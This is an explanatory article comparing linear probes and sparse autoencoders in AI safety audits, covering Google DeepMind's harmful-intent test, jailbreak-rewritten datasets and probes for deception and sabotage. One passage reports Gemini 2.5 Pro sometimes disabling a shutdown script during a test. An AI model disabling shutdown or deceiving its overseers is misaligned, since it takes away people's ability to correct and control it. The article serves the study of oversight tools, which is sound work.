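# The cost-effectiveness of linear probes and sparse autoencoders in AI safety audits

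## What the two methods are and what a safety audit asks of them

In a safety audit, an auditor examines a language model for dangerous abilities or habits, before its release or during its use. The auditor can send prompts and read the replies, and with access to the model's internals can also read the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that checks those numbers for one property the auditor named beforehand, such as harmful intent in a user's request. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate neural network that breaks the same numbers down into thousands or millions of candidate concepts, which nobody has to name beforehand.

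A probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and very little computing, whereas the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models took more than a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Whether the extra computing is useful depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Activations and the residual stream

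A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, has 42 layers. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds its own result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones only through it.

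An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a model of moderate size, it has a few thousand entries. Probes and SAEs can both take residual stream activations from a chosen layer as input, so an auditor can compare them on the same data.

### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The weighted sum w·x is found by multiplying each number in x by the weight in the same position and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts any score s to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for harmful intent had the weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the weighted sum would be 2 −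 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives a score of 1.0, and the probability of harmful intent is 0.73. For another prompt, with x = (−1, 1, 1), the score is −2.0 and the probability is 0.12.

Training a probe means finding w and b from labelled examples while the language model stays frozen. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, minimise the logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over all examples, where s is the probe's score and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A score of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31 if the label is positive and 1.31 if it is negative, so training favours weights that produce scores with the same sign as the label. A simpler way to find w is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature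 of LLM Residual Streams*, used this approach and a refinement of it on 12 small open models, with 100 labelled examples per class.

A probe learns what counts as dangerous entirely from its labels, so their source matters. Llorente-Saguer took harmful requests from the public dataset AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Deception is harder to label, because the same sentence can be honest or dishonest depending on the intent behind it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) addresses this with pairs of training examples in which the model's reply is the same factual statement. In one example, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) asks for honesty, and in the other it asks for dishonesty. A logistic regression on the residual stream then learns to tell the two apart. The researchers drop the last five tokens of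 each reply, so the classifier works on a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", without the words that make the sentence true or false. Such a probe detects the effect of an instruction to deceive, and only further tests can show whether it also works on a model that deceives without one.

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. There is also no single correct w. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer of the same models in two ways, taking either the largest values across the prompt's tokens or the values at the last token only, and got two harm directions about 73 degrees apart. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. This hardly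 matters for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but it limits what an auditor can conclude about why a model behaves as it does.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

It is hard to list what a model represents by examining its individual neurons without labels, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one concept's direction picks up a little of any other concept that is active. If each concept is absent from most inputs, this interference is rare, and the network gains more from representing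 extra concepts than it loses to interference.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

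If a model with a few thousand dimensions does hold many more concepts than that, then a method that looks for at most a few thousand directions cannot list them all. The dictionary has to be larger than the activation, and this is why SAEs have the shape they have. An encoder maps the activation x to a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

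Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The entries of the dictionary are called latents, and z holds the value of each latent for the activation at hand. The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues used, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer active latent. Other designs penalise the sum of the latents' values, or keep only the K largest values and set the rest to zero. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* range from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and each was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text.

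In a small example from Shi and colleagues, three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Only the first is active, with strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The encoder measures the activation along each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. Zeroing the negatives leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 and recovers (2, 0) exactly. But if all three concepts are active at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active concepts.

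A linear probe has no such zeroing step, which can in theory put it at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts stored at opposite ends of a single dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a readout with zeroing recovers both values almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. But that limit applies to recovering a concept's exact value. A threshold on the linear readout still detects the first concept whenever the second is absent, so zeroing loses most of its theoretical advantage when the task is only to detect a concept.

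Training produces latents without names. To describe one, researchers gather texts on which its value is high and texts on which it is low, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. To test the description, they can have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain the concept, then check whether the marks agree with the latent's values. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists descriptions such as "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia".

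SAE latents often don't match concepts one to one, and a plausible description of a latent is weak evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest on a direction. They found a pattern for 80 per cent of the model's own coordinates and for 82 per cent of random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data.

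The sparsity penalty can also stop a latent from activating on some of the cases it should detect, a problem called absorption. Whenever the word "short" appears, so does a word beginning with S, so a dictionary can use one fewer active latent, with no loss in reconstruction, if its latent for "short" also encodes the first letter. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found this in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". An auditor who relied on the S latent as a detector would miss those cases without any warning.

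### Three classifiers for one property

An auditor with a trained SAE can build a classifier for a named property from the raw activation, one latent, or a small number k of latents.

| Input | Formula | What the labels settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation (linear probe) | p = sigmoid(w·x + b) | a weight for every number in the activation |
| One latent (SAE probe, k = 1) | p = sigmoid(a·z₁ + b) | which latent to use, its weight and the offset b |
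| k latents (SAE probe) | p = sigmoid(a₁z₁ + … + aₖzₖ + b) | which k latents to use, their weights and the offset b |

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients, and applies it to neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to SAE latents. They ran the labelled examples through the SAE's encoder, ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between the positive and negative classes, and fitted a logistic regression to the top k. They used k = 16 when they wanted a classifier a person could read, and k = 128 for performance. An SAE probe therefore needs labels to select the latents for a particular danger, even though the SAE learns its dictionary without them.

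Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that SAE probes could do well because, if latents approximate the concepts the model really uses, a classifier that depends on a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Peng and colleagues reason that SAE probes could do poorly because a reconstruction gives the classifier less information than the original activation does. Both effects are plausible, and only experiments can show which is larger.

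### How to score a classifier

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

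Anyone using a probe has to set a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags one of the two harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is therefore 50 per cent. A deployed monitor needs a far lower rate, since even 1 per cent means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

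A method can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Llorente-Saguer's refined probe caught 79.7 per cent of harmful prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.982. The simple difference of averages had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6 per cent. A safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30 per cent. Comparisons that report only AUROC therefore omit much of what an operator would want to know.

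Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses data that differ in kind from the training data. It guards against spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the property. In Llorente-Saguer's sources, for example, the AdvBench requests all ended in a full stop and most of the Alpaca instructions did not, so a classifier that checked only the last character would have looked nearly perfect. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and also tested the probes on three collections not used in training, one of which contained only harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Kantamneni and colleagues made OOD sets by, for instance, changing the language of a text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The OOD result usually deserves more weight in safety work, because people who want to misuse a model will try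 wordings that are not in the training set.

### Known-target questions and open-ended search

All of these measures require the auditor to know what to detect. In a known-target question, the auditor names the property, such as whether a request seeks help with a crime or whether an answer is a deliberate falsehood. In an open-ended search, the auditor tries to find out what is wrong with a model without specifying what to look for. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe concepts as inputs to the first task and outputs of the second. The concept found in a search may be a familiar one. An auditor who knows what flattery is may still have no reason to suspect that a particular model flatters people who mention their job title.

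An SAE is an unsupervised method, so it can find a property without labels for it. Peng and colleagues describe how researchers used one to learn what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, picked out the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis that the researchers could test directly on the headlines. A latent that responds to only half of the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis, and a wrong hypothesis will fail the test. Once an auditor has confirmed a hypothesis about a danger in a model, they can use a linear probe to monitor for it.

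The two tasks are less distinct than this suggests. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind team's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks described dangers that an auditor can name but cannot isolate with data. For example, a model that outputs what it computes to be true and one that outputs what people already believe may give the same answers on every example that a human can label. Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases of this kind. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. According to a further comment, it was also unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and have no large upfront cost.

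Smith and colleagues' team deprioritised basic SAE research in March 2025 after linear probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent. They and other critics of SAEs argue that a costly method should beat a cheap classifier on tasks that people care about. Defenders reply that the danger in those tasks is known in advance, and that an audit must also find dangers for which nobody thought to collect labels.

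## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and its decision of March 2025

During 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of its time on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. These scores improved, but they did not measure whether the latents were useful. Smith and colleagues on the team therefore tested SAEs on a practical task against the simplest method that could do it.

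### The choice of task and the prediction

Nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. The team therefore looked for indirect evidence. It reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems later, such as recognising a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already help with easier ones. It wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability and might suit SAEs, and chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team would have counted the SAE classifier as a success even if it only came close to the linear probe, provided it worked in a clearly different way.

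The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, because training fits it directly to the labels. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to do better on out-of-distribution data, because it should have less room for spurious correlations. The second prediction depended on harmful intent being a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and the phrasing typical of people who try to get round a model's safeguards, and on the SAE having latents for those concepts.

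### The design

Smith and colleagues read activations at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled each request by the user's intent, regardless of how the model responded. For training, they took harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution set combined AdvBench, an internal set of chat data, and a collection of prompts that sound toxic but are not, which models often refuse by mistake.

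The team then made the task harder by rewriting many of the prompts. Some rewrites were jailbreaks, worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Others kept the text of a harmful request but asked the model only to do something innocuous with it, such as count its words. A classifier that reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these. The training data contained four jailbreaks and two innocuous templates, and the OOD set contained two new ones of each kind. Where the available rewrites varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

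To get one verdict per prompt, the team tried two methods: taking each value's maximum across the prompt's tokens, and reading only the token that closes the user's turn. The maximum worked slightly better. The difference was probably small because the model already gathers information about the request at the closing token, so reading the other tokens added little.

The first SAE results were poor, and the team suspected that its choice of training data had put the method at a disadvantage. It had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without replies from the chat model, so they might have lacked latents for concepts specific to conversation. The team then trained them further (finetuned them) on real chat exchanges. It also tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some of the latents before finetuning, and adding prompts from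 the harmful-intent task to the finetuning data. All the versions that included chat replies did about equally well, and the team used the finetuned ones because they were the quickest to make.

### The results

The linear probe was almost perfect on all three sets. The table shows its AUROC and how much a linear probe lost when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals.

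| | Training | Validation or test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss with original SAE's reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with finetuned SAE's reconstructions | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

SAE probes with a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best latent from a finetuned SAE sometimes came close to the linear probe on the OOD set. The team also tried probes with 2 to 50 latents, choosing them either by the difference in their average values between the classes or by a regression that pushes most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results. With enough latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half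 of the gap.

Smith and colleagues give two accounts of how many latents were enough. In their summary, about 20 latents fit the training set, but OOD performance is "distinctly worse". In the detailed results, five or more latents close most of the gap to the linear probe, though a small one generally remains. Both accounts show a shortfall, but neither is a reliable guide to its exact size.

The reconstruction figures are more precise. An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair out of 1,000. With a loss of 0.048, the AUROC is about 0.951, and the error rises to about one pair in 20. These errors come from what the SAE left out when it rebuilt the activation, because this probe could use every number in the reconstruction and was not restricted to a few latents. The omission hardly mattered on familiar prompts, but the loss on the OOD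 set was 27 times the loss on test data for the original SAE and 16 times for the finetuned one.

The linear probe's score was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best roughly tie with it. A harder OOD set might have separated the methods differently. Many of the jailbreaks the team considered were variations on role-play, so training on some may have prepared the probe for others. The team also scored its classifiers by AUROC, not by how many harmful prompts they caught at a low false positive rate.

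Other researchers' probes for malicious prompts have generalised badly. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were over 98 per cent accurate on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on out-of-distribution data, with some falling to almost zero. The researchers concluded that their probes had learned superficial patterns. Part of such a fall could come from a threshold that no longer suits the new data, which would lower accuracy but not AUROC. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that every linear probe for harmful intent will generalise as well as Google DeepMind's. That team had included innocuous requests with alarming content in its training data and had removed several formatting differences between the classes, and both steps probably helped.

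### Explanations for the shortfall

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations and guessed that several were true. One is that harmful intent, as the datasets define it, isn't a simple function of a few concepts. In that case, a classifier that used only a few latents would perform poorly even if the SAE were perfect. This might be because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the labels reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the rules. But then it is odd that a linear probe generalised so well.

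Two other explanations concern the quality of the SAEs. The latents might be imprecise versions of the right concepts, or the dictionary might lack some of the right directions, so that the classifier has to approximate them with the latents it has. If the dictionary had contained everything relevant, a probe on the reconstructions would have matched the probe on the raw activations. It did not, so missing information is at least part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, repeating the experiment with a series of SAEs with smaller reconstruction error should close the gap. If the gap remained as the error approached zero, the assumption that a few concepts are enough would more likely be at fault.

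The last explanation is that an SAE learns latents for spurious correlations just as readily as for real signals. A latent for a type of punctuation may be clean and interpretable, and a classifier that can choose only a few latents may still choose that one. A person could fix this by reading the descriptions of the chosen latents and deleting the irrelevant ones. Marks considered this a fair test of interpretability, unlike a test in which the SAE only limits the number of inputs to a classifier. The team had already partly addressed this point by using latents to find such patterns and then removing the patterns from the data, which helped both kinds of classifier.

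Marks also objected to the inference from the result, arguing that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, its sparse probes might generalise no better than linear ones. The hypothesis under test was that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. Marks thought the failure should lower expectations of interpretability in general more than expectations of SAEs in particular. He did not count the linear probe as an interpretability method here, because the team used it only to classify and never examined the direction it found.

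Nanda replied to Marks that a slightly worse result from the SAE would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested it had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. This reply is adequate for choosing a tool, because an auditor who needs to detect harmful requests has no reason to pay for an SAE that detects them less well, whatever the cause.

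A reader of the post suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps heavily with harmful intent but differs from the benchmark's definition in borderline cases. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it described the model more faithfully. The reader proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The model's concept would be the relevant one for that task, so scoring lower than a probe there would be stronger evidence against SAEs.

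### The question marks in the dataset

SAEs did prove useful in an early version of the experiment. The team looked at which latents best separated the HarmBench prompts from the Alpaca prompts, and one of the best appeared to respond to question marks. The team then checked the data and found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions.

A linear probe trained on those data could have scored well by treating a question mark as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It would then have tended to miss harmful requests phrased as questions. Such a flaw is not visible in a probe's several thousand weights, and Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone unless they had read through the examples. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison.

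The winning method was therefore a linear probe trained on data that the team had cleaned with the help of an SAE. The team acknowledged that this biased the comparison somewhat against SAEs. The size of the bias depends on whether a simpler method would have found the same flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores. Counting punctuation in the two classes would also have exposed the question marks, if someone had thought to do it. The episode therefore supports using SAEs to inspect training data, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

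Because the flaw was in the text rather than in Gemma, an SAE for one model can help to check the data for a probe on another. An auditor could run a dataset through a small open model with published SAEs, then train the probe on the larger model under audit. This would avoid most of the upfront cost of training an SAE for the larger model.

### What the team deprioritised

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool, said it was not committing to giving up on them, and did not advise everyone else to stop. It considered them promising for exploratory debugging, when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. But it no longer expected SAEs or related methods to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field had put too much into them.

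The same post describes another experiment, an example of the work that the team deprioritized. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the average number of active latents, so a few latents can be active very often if the others are rare enough to compensate. These frequent latents are often hard to interpret. The team added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, and trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma. The change removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. The team had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as probing, and was not sure that removing those latents was right, since some might represent real properties of the model that nobody yet understood.

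The harmful-intent result was only one reason for the decision. Smith and colleagues called it disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. Three papers from around the same time also reported negative results: Kantamneni and colleagues across 113 classification tasks, Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and Wu and colleagues on steering models, using their benchmark AxBench. Most of the successes that had been properly compared with simple methods were on narrow or artificial problems, such as recognising a particular kind of computer code. Nanda told Marks that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them should not have been so hard.

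The team still wanted researchers to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks, or to look for much cheaper ways to train them even at some loss of quality, instead of competing over small gains in reconstruction. It was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design that had reduced absorption. The team itself planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and the differences between versions of a model. It said it might return to SAEs if someone made real progress on their main flaws.

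### The restated view of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues set out a broader change of strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up its goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It now proposed to start from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a measurable proxy task on current models, and try more complicated methods only after the simplest ones had failed.

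SAEs were one of the main examples. The team wrote that it had learned little in its first months of work on them, because a lower reconstruction error is hard to interpret without knowing how much error a given use can tolerate. It had learned far more from practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that a researcher who has something clear to study does better to build a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues had argued much the same in June. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day, described SAEs as "pretty great" for finding unexpected hypotheses, but said that they work less well than linear probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour) for detecting or changing a known concept. He also told the careers advice organisation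 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

One example of discovery came from a study of why models make up facts. Researchers supervised by the team found latents that seemed to be active when the model knew facts about a person or thing in the text, and others that were active when it did not. Nobody had trained the SAE specifically to detect familiar names. By changing these latents, the researchers could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know something it knew. These changes in behaviour matched the researchers' hypothesis, which makes them better evidence for it than a plausible description of the latents would be.

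*A Pragmatic Vision* also describes cases where simpler methods were preferable even though the cause of a behaviour was unknown. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. To find out whether this was a sign of a drive for self-preservation, the team read the model's written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, Gemini always complied. An SAE might have suggested the same hypothesis, but reading the reasoning took much less work. SAEs therefore have a role in open-ended search, but they are not necessarily the best method for it.

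### Critics of the pragmatic turn

The best-known objections concern the research that would be lost if everyone demanded quick, measurable results. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can identify the practical benefits of the most important discoveries in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict them before developing their theories. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, made a similar case in a talk. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) says that Venetian glassmakers were producing useful spectacles when Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical reason and changed astronomy. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of the day. Bau agreed and amended the text.

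The team had already partly conceded the point, accepting that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and reporting that its own members disagreed about how much of it there should be. It argued that interpretability researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher would do more good by moving towards practical problems. It suggested exploring freely for a limited period, often two weeks, and then looking for a concrete prediction to test. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo later clarified that he was complaining about a shortage of scientific approaches as opposed to engineering ones. The two still disagreed about whether we can rely on engineering alone to reduce the risks from AI, which comparing SAEs with probes cannot settle.

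Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a more specific defence of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that a fix nobody understands may fail without warning on a future model, whereas someone who knows why it works can tell which changes would break it. Linear probes have this weakness, because they can keep giving confident scores after the pattern they depend on has stopped tracking the danger. As evidence of progress, Gao compared two explanations of simple behaviours. One from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, while the newer one needed about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao's team obtained the newer explanation by training new models designed to be simple inside, and Gao acknowledged that every current method still scores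 zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model.

Another dispute was about how well current models represent future ones. Researchers can sometimes make a model reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer for it. One commenter expected this to stop working once models learn to recognise the trick, and preferred to test methods on models trained to resist it. Nanda preferred to study behaviour that arises naturally, because an artificial model may have quirks that real models don't. It is also unclear how well the harmful-intent test represents future models, because the model tested had no reason to hide anything from the probe.

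A third proposal, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), keeps the short list of readable concepts but obtains it differently. One network compresses a model's activations into a few concepts, and a second network predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. An SAE learns to rebuild activations, so it can use much of its dictionary for details that don't affect the model's behaviour. The proposed method is instead trained to find concepts that help predict behaviour. On this view, sparse concepts are valuable because people can inspect them, and it matters less whether they solve superposition.

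These critics defended the search for deeper understanding, in Gao's case with methods other than standard SAEs, but none disputed that a linear probe had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful intent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work over the past year, shifting from fully decomposing networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reading that reasoning, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, may therefore reveal less in future, and auditors will have more need of methods that inspect activations directly.

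## Wider comparisons: 113 classification tasks, jailbreaks and deception

Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test covered one property in one model. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the same two methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Researchers elsewhere have since run similar comparisons on jailbreaks and false answers.

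### The 113 tasks and the "quiver of arrows"

The tasks included deciding whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a text message is spam. For each text, the researchers read the layer 20 activation at the last token. They compared SAE probes with five methods that use the raw activation: the linear probe, a linear probe on the activation's principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

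A researcher who trains dozens of SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some that look good by luck. The study's "quiver of arrows" test avoids this by imitating a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation data, and only then measures it on the test data. The researchers did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC is what the SAE probes contributed, and it can be negative. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner picks the SAE probe because of its higher validation score, and test AUROC falls by 0.02.

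In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. An SAE probe can still be the better choice for a particular task, as it was for Rakuten's personal-data filter. But an auditor would need to recognise such tasks in advance, and validation scores were not a reliable way to do so.

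Linear probes leave little room for improvement when they have plenty of clean data, so the researchers also made the tasks harder in four ways. The last was covariate shift, in which the kind of text changes but the property to detect stays the same.

| Difficulty | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver of arrows | no average gain |
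| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | quiver of arrows | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the labels flipped | linear probe against one SAE probe | no average gain |
| Covariate shift | a new kind of test text, on eight tasks | linear probe against one SAE probe | often worse |

In the label-noise and covariate-shift tests, the validation data were mislabelled or unlike the test data. A practitioner could not have used them to choose a method, so the researchers compared two fixed classifiers. In the other tests, SAE probes had plenty of opportunity to help, since the procedure picked them on as many as 40 tasks. This was partly because several methods often had perfect validation scores when examples were very scarce, and the researchers broke those ties in favour of the SAE.

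The eight shifted test sets, with 300 examples each, are the most relevant to safety. Two were existing, harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference. Three contained translated text, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English text and 0.64 on the French. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so it represented an English phrase and not the general concept its description suggested.

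The researchers also tested whether reading the latents' descriptions could repair an SAE probe, as people had proposed after Google DeepMind's result. On three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift in the data had lowered it. The descriptions were a poor guide to which latents would generalise. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last, apparently one for laboratory equipment, had the highest OOD score of the eight.

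The researchers chose layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, but a concept spread over many latents at that layer might need only a few at another. They did not test covariate shift when they repeated the study on Llama, so the evidence on covariate shift comes from eight datasets and one model. Some tasks were also easier than they looked. A single latent sorted three news-topic datasets almost perfectly, apparently by text length.

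Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features to test whether faulty labels might explain the gap between SAEs and linear probes. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. Because the labels were exact and the features certainly existed, the gap in this test must come from the SAEs themselves.

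### How better baselines removed early advantages

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes could slightly outperform linear probes at recognising text about biological weapons. They took each latent's maximum value across all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic method on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent.

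That comparison let the SAE probe use the whole text and restricted the linear probe to the last token. Anthropic's researchers had tried to even things out by also giving their linear probe the maximum of each number in the activation. This works poorly, because a single number in an activation, unlike a good latent, usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

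score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

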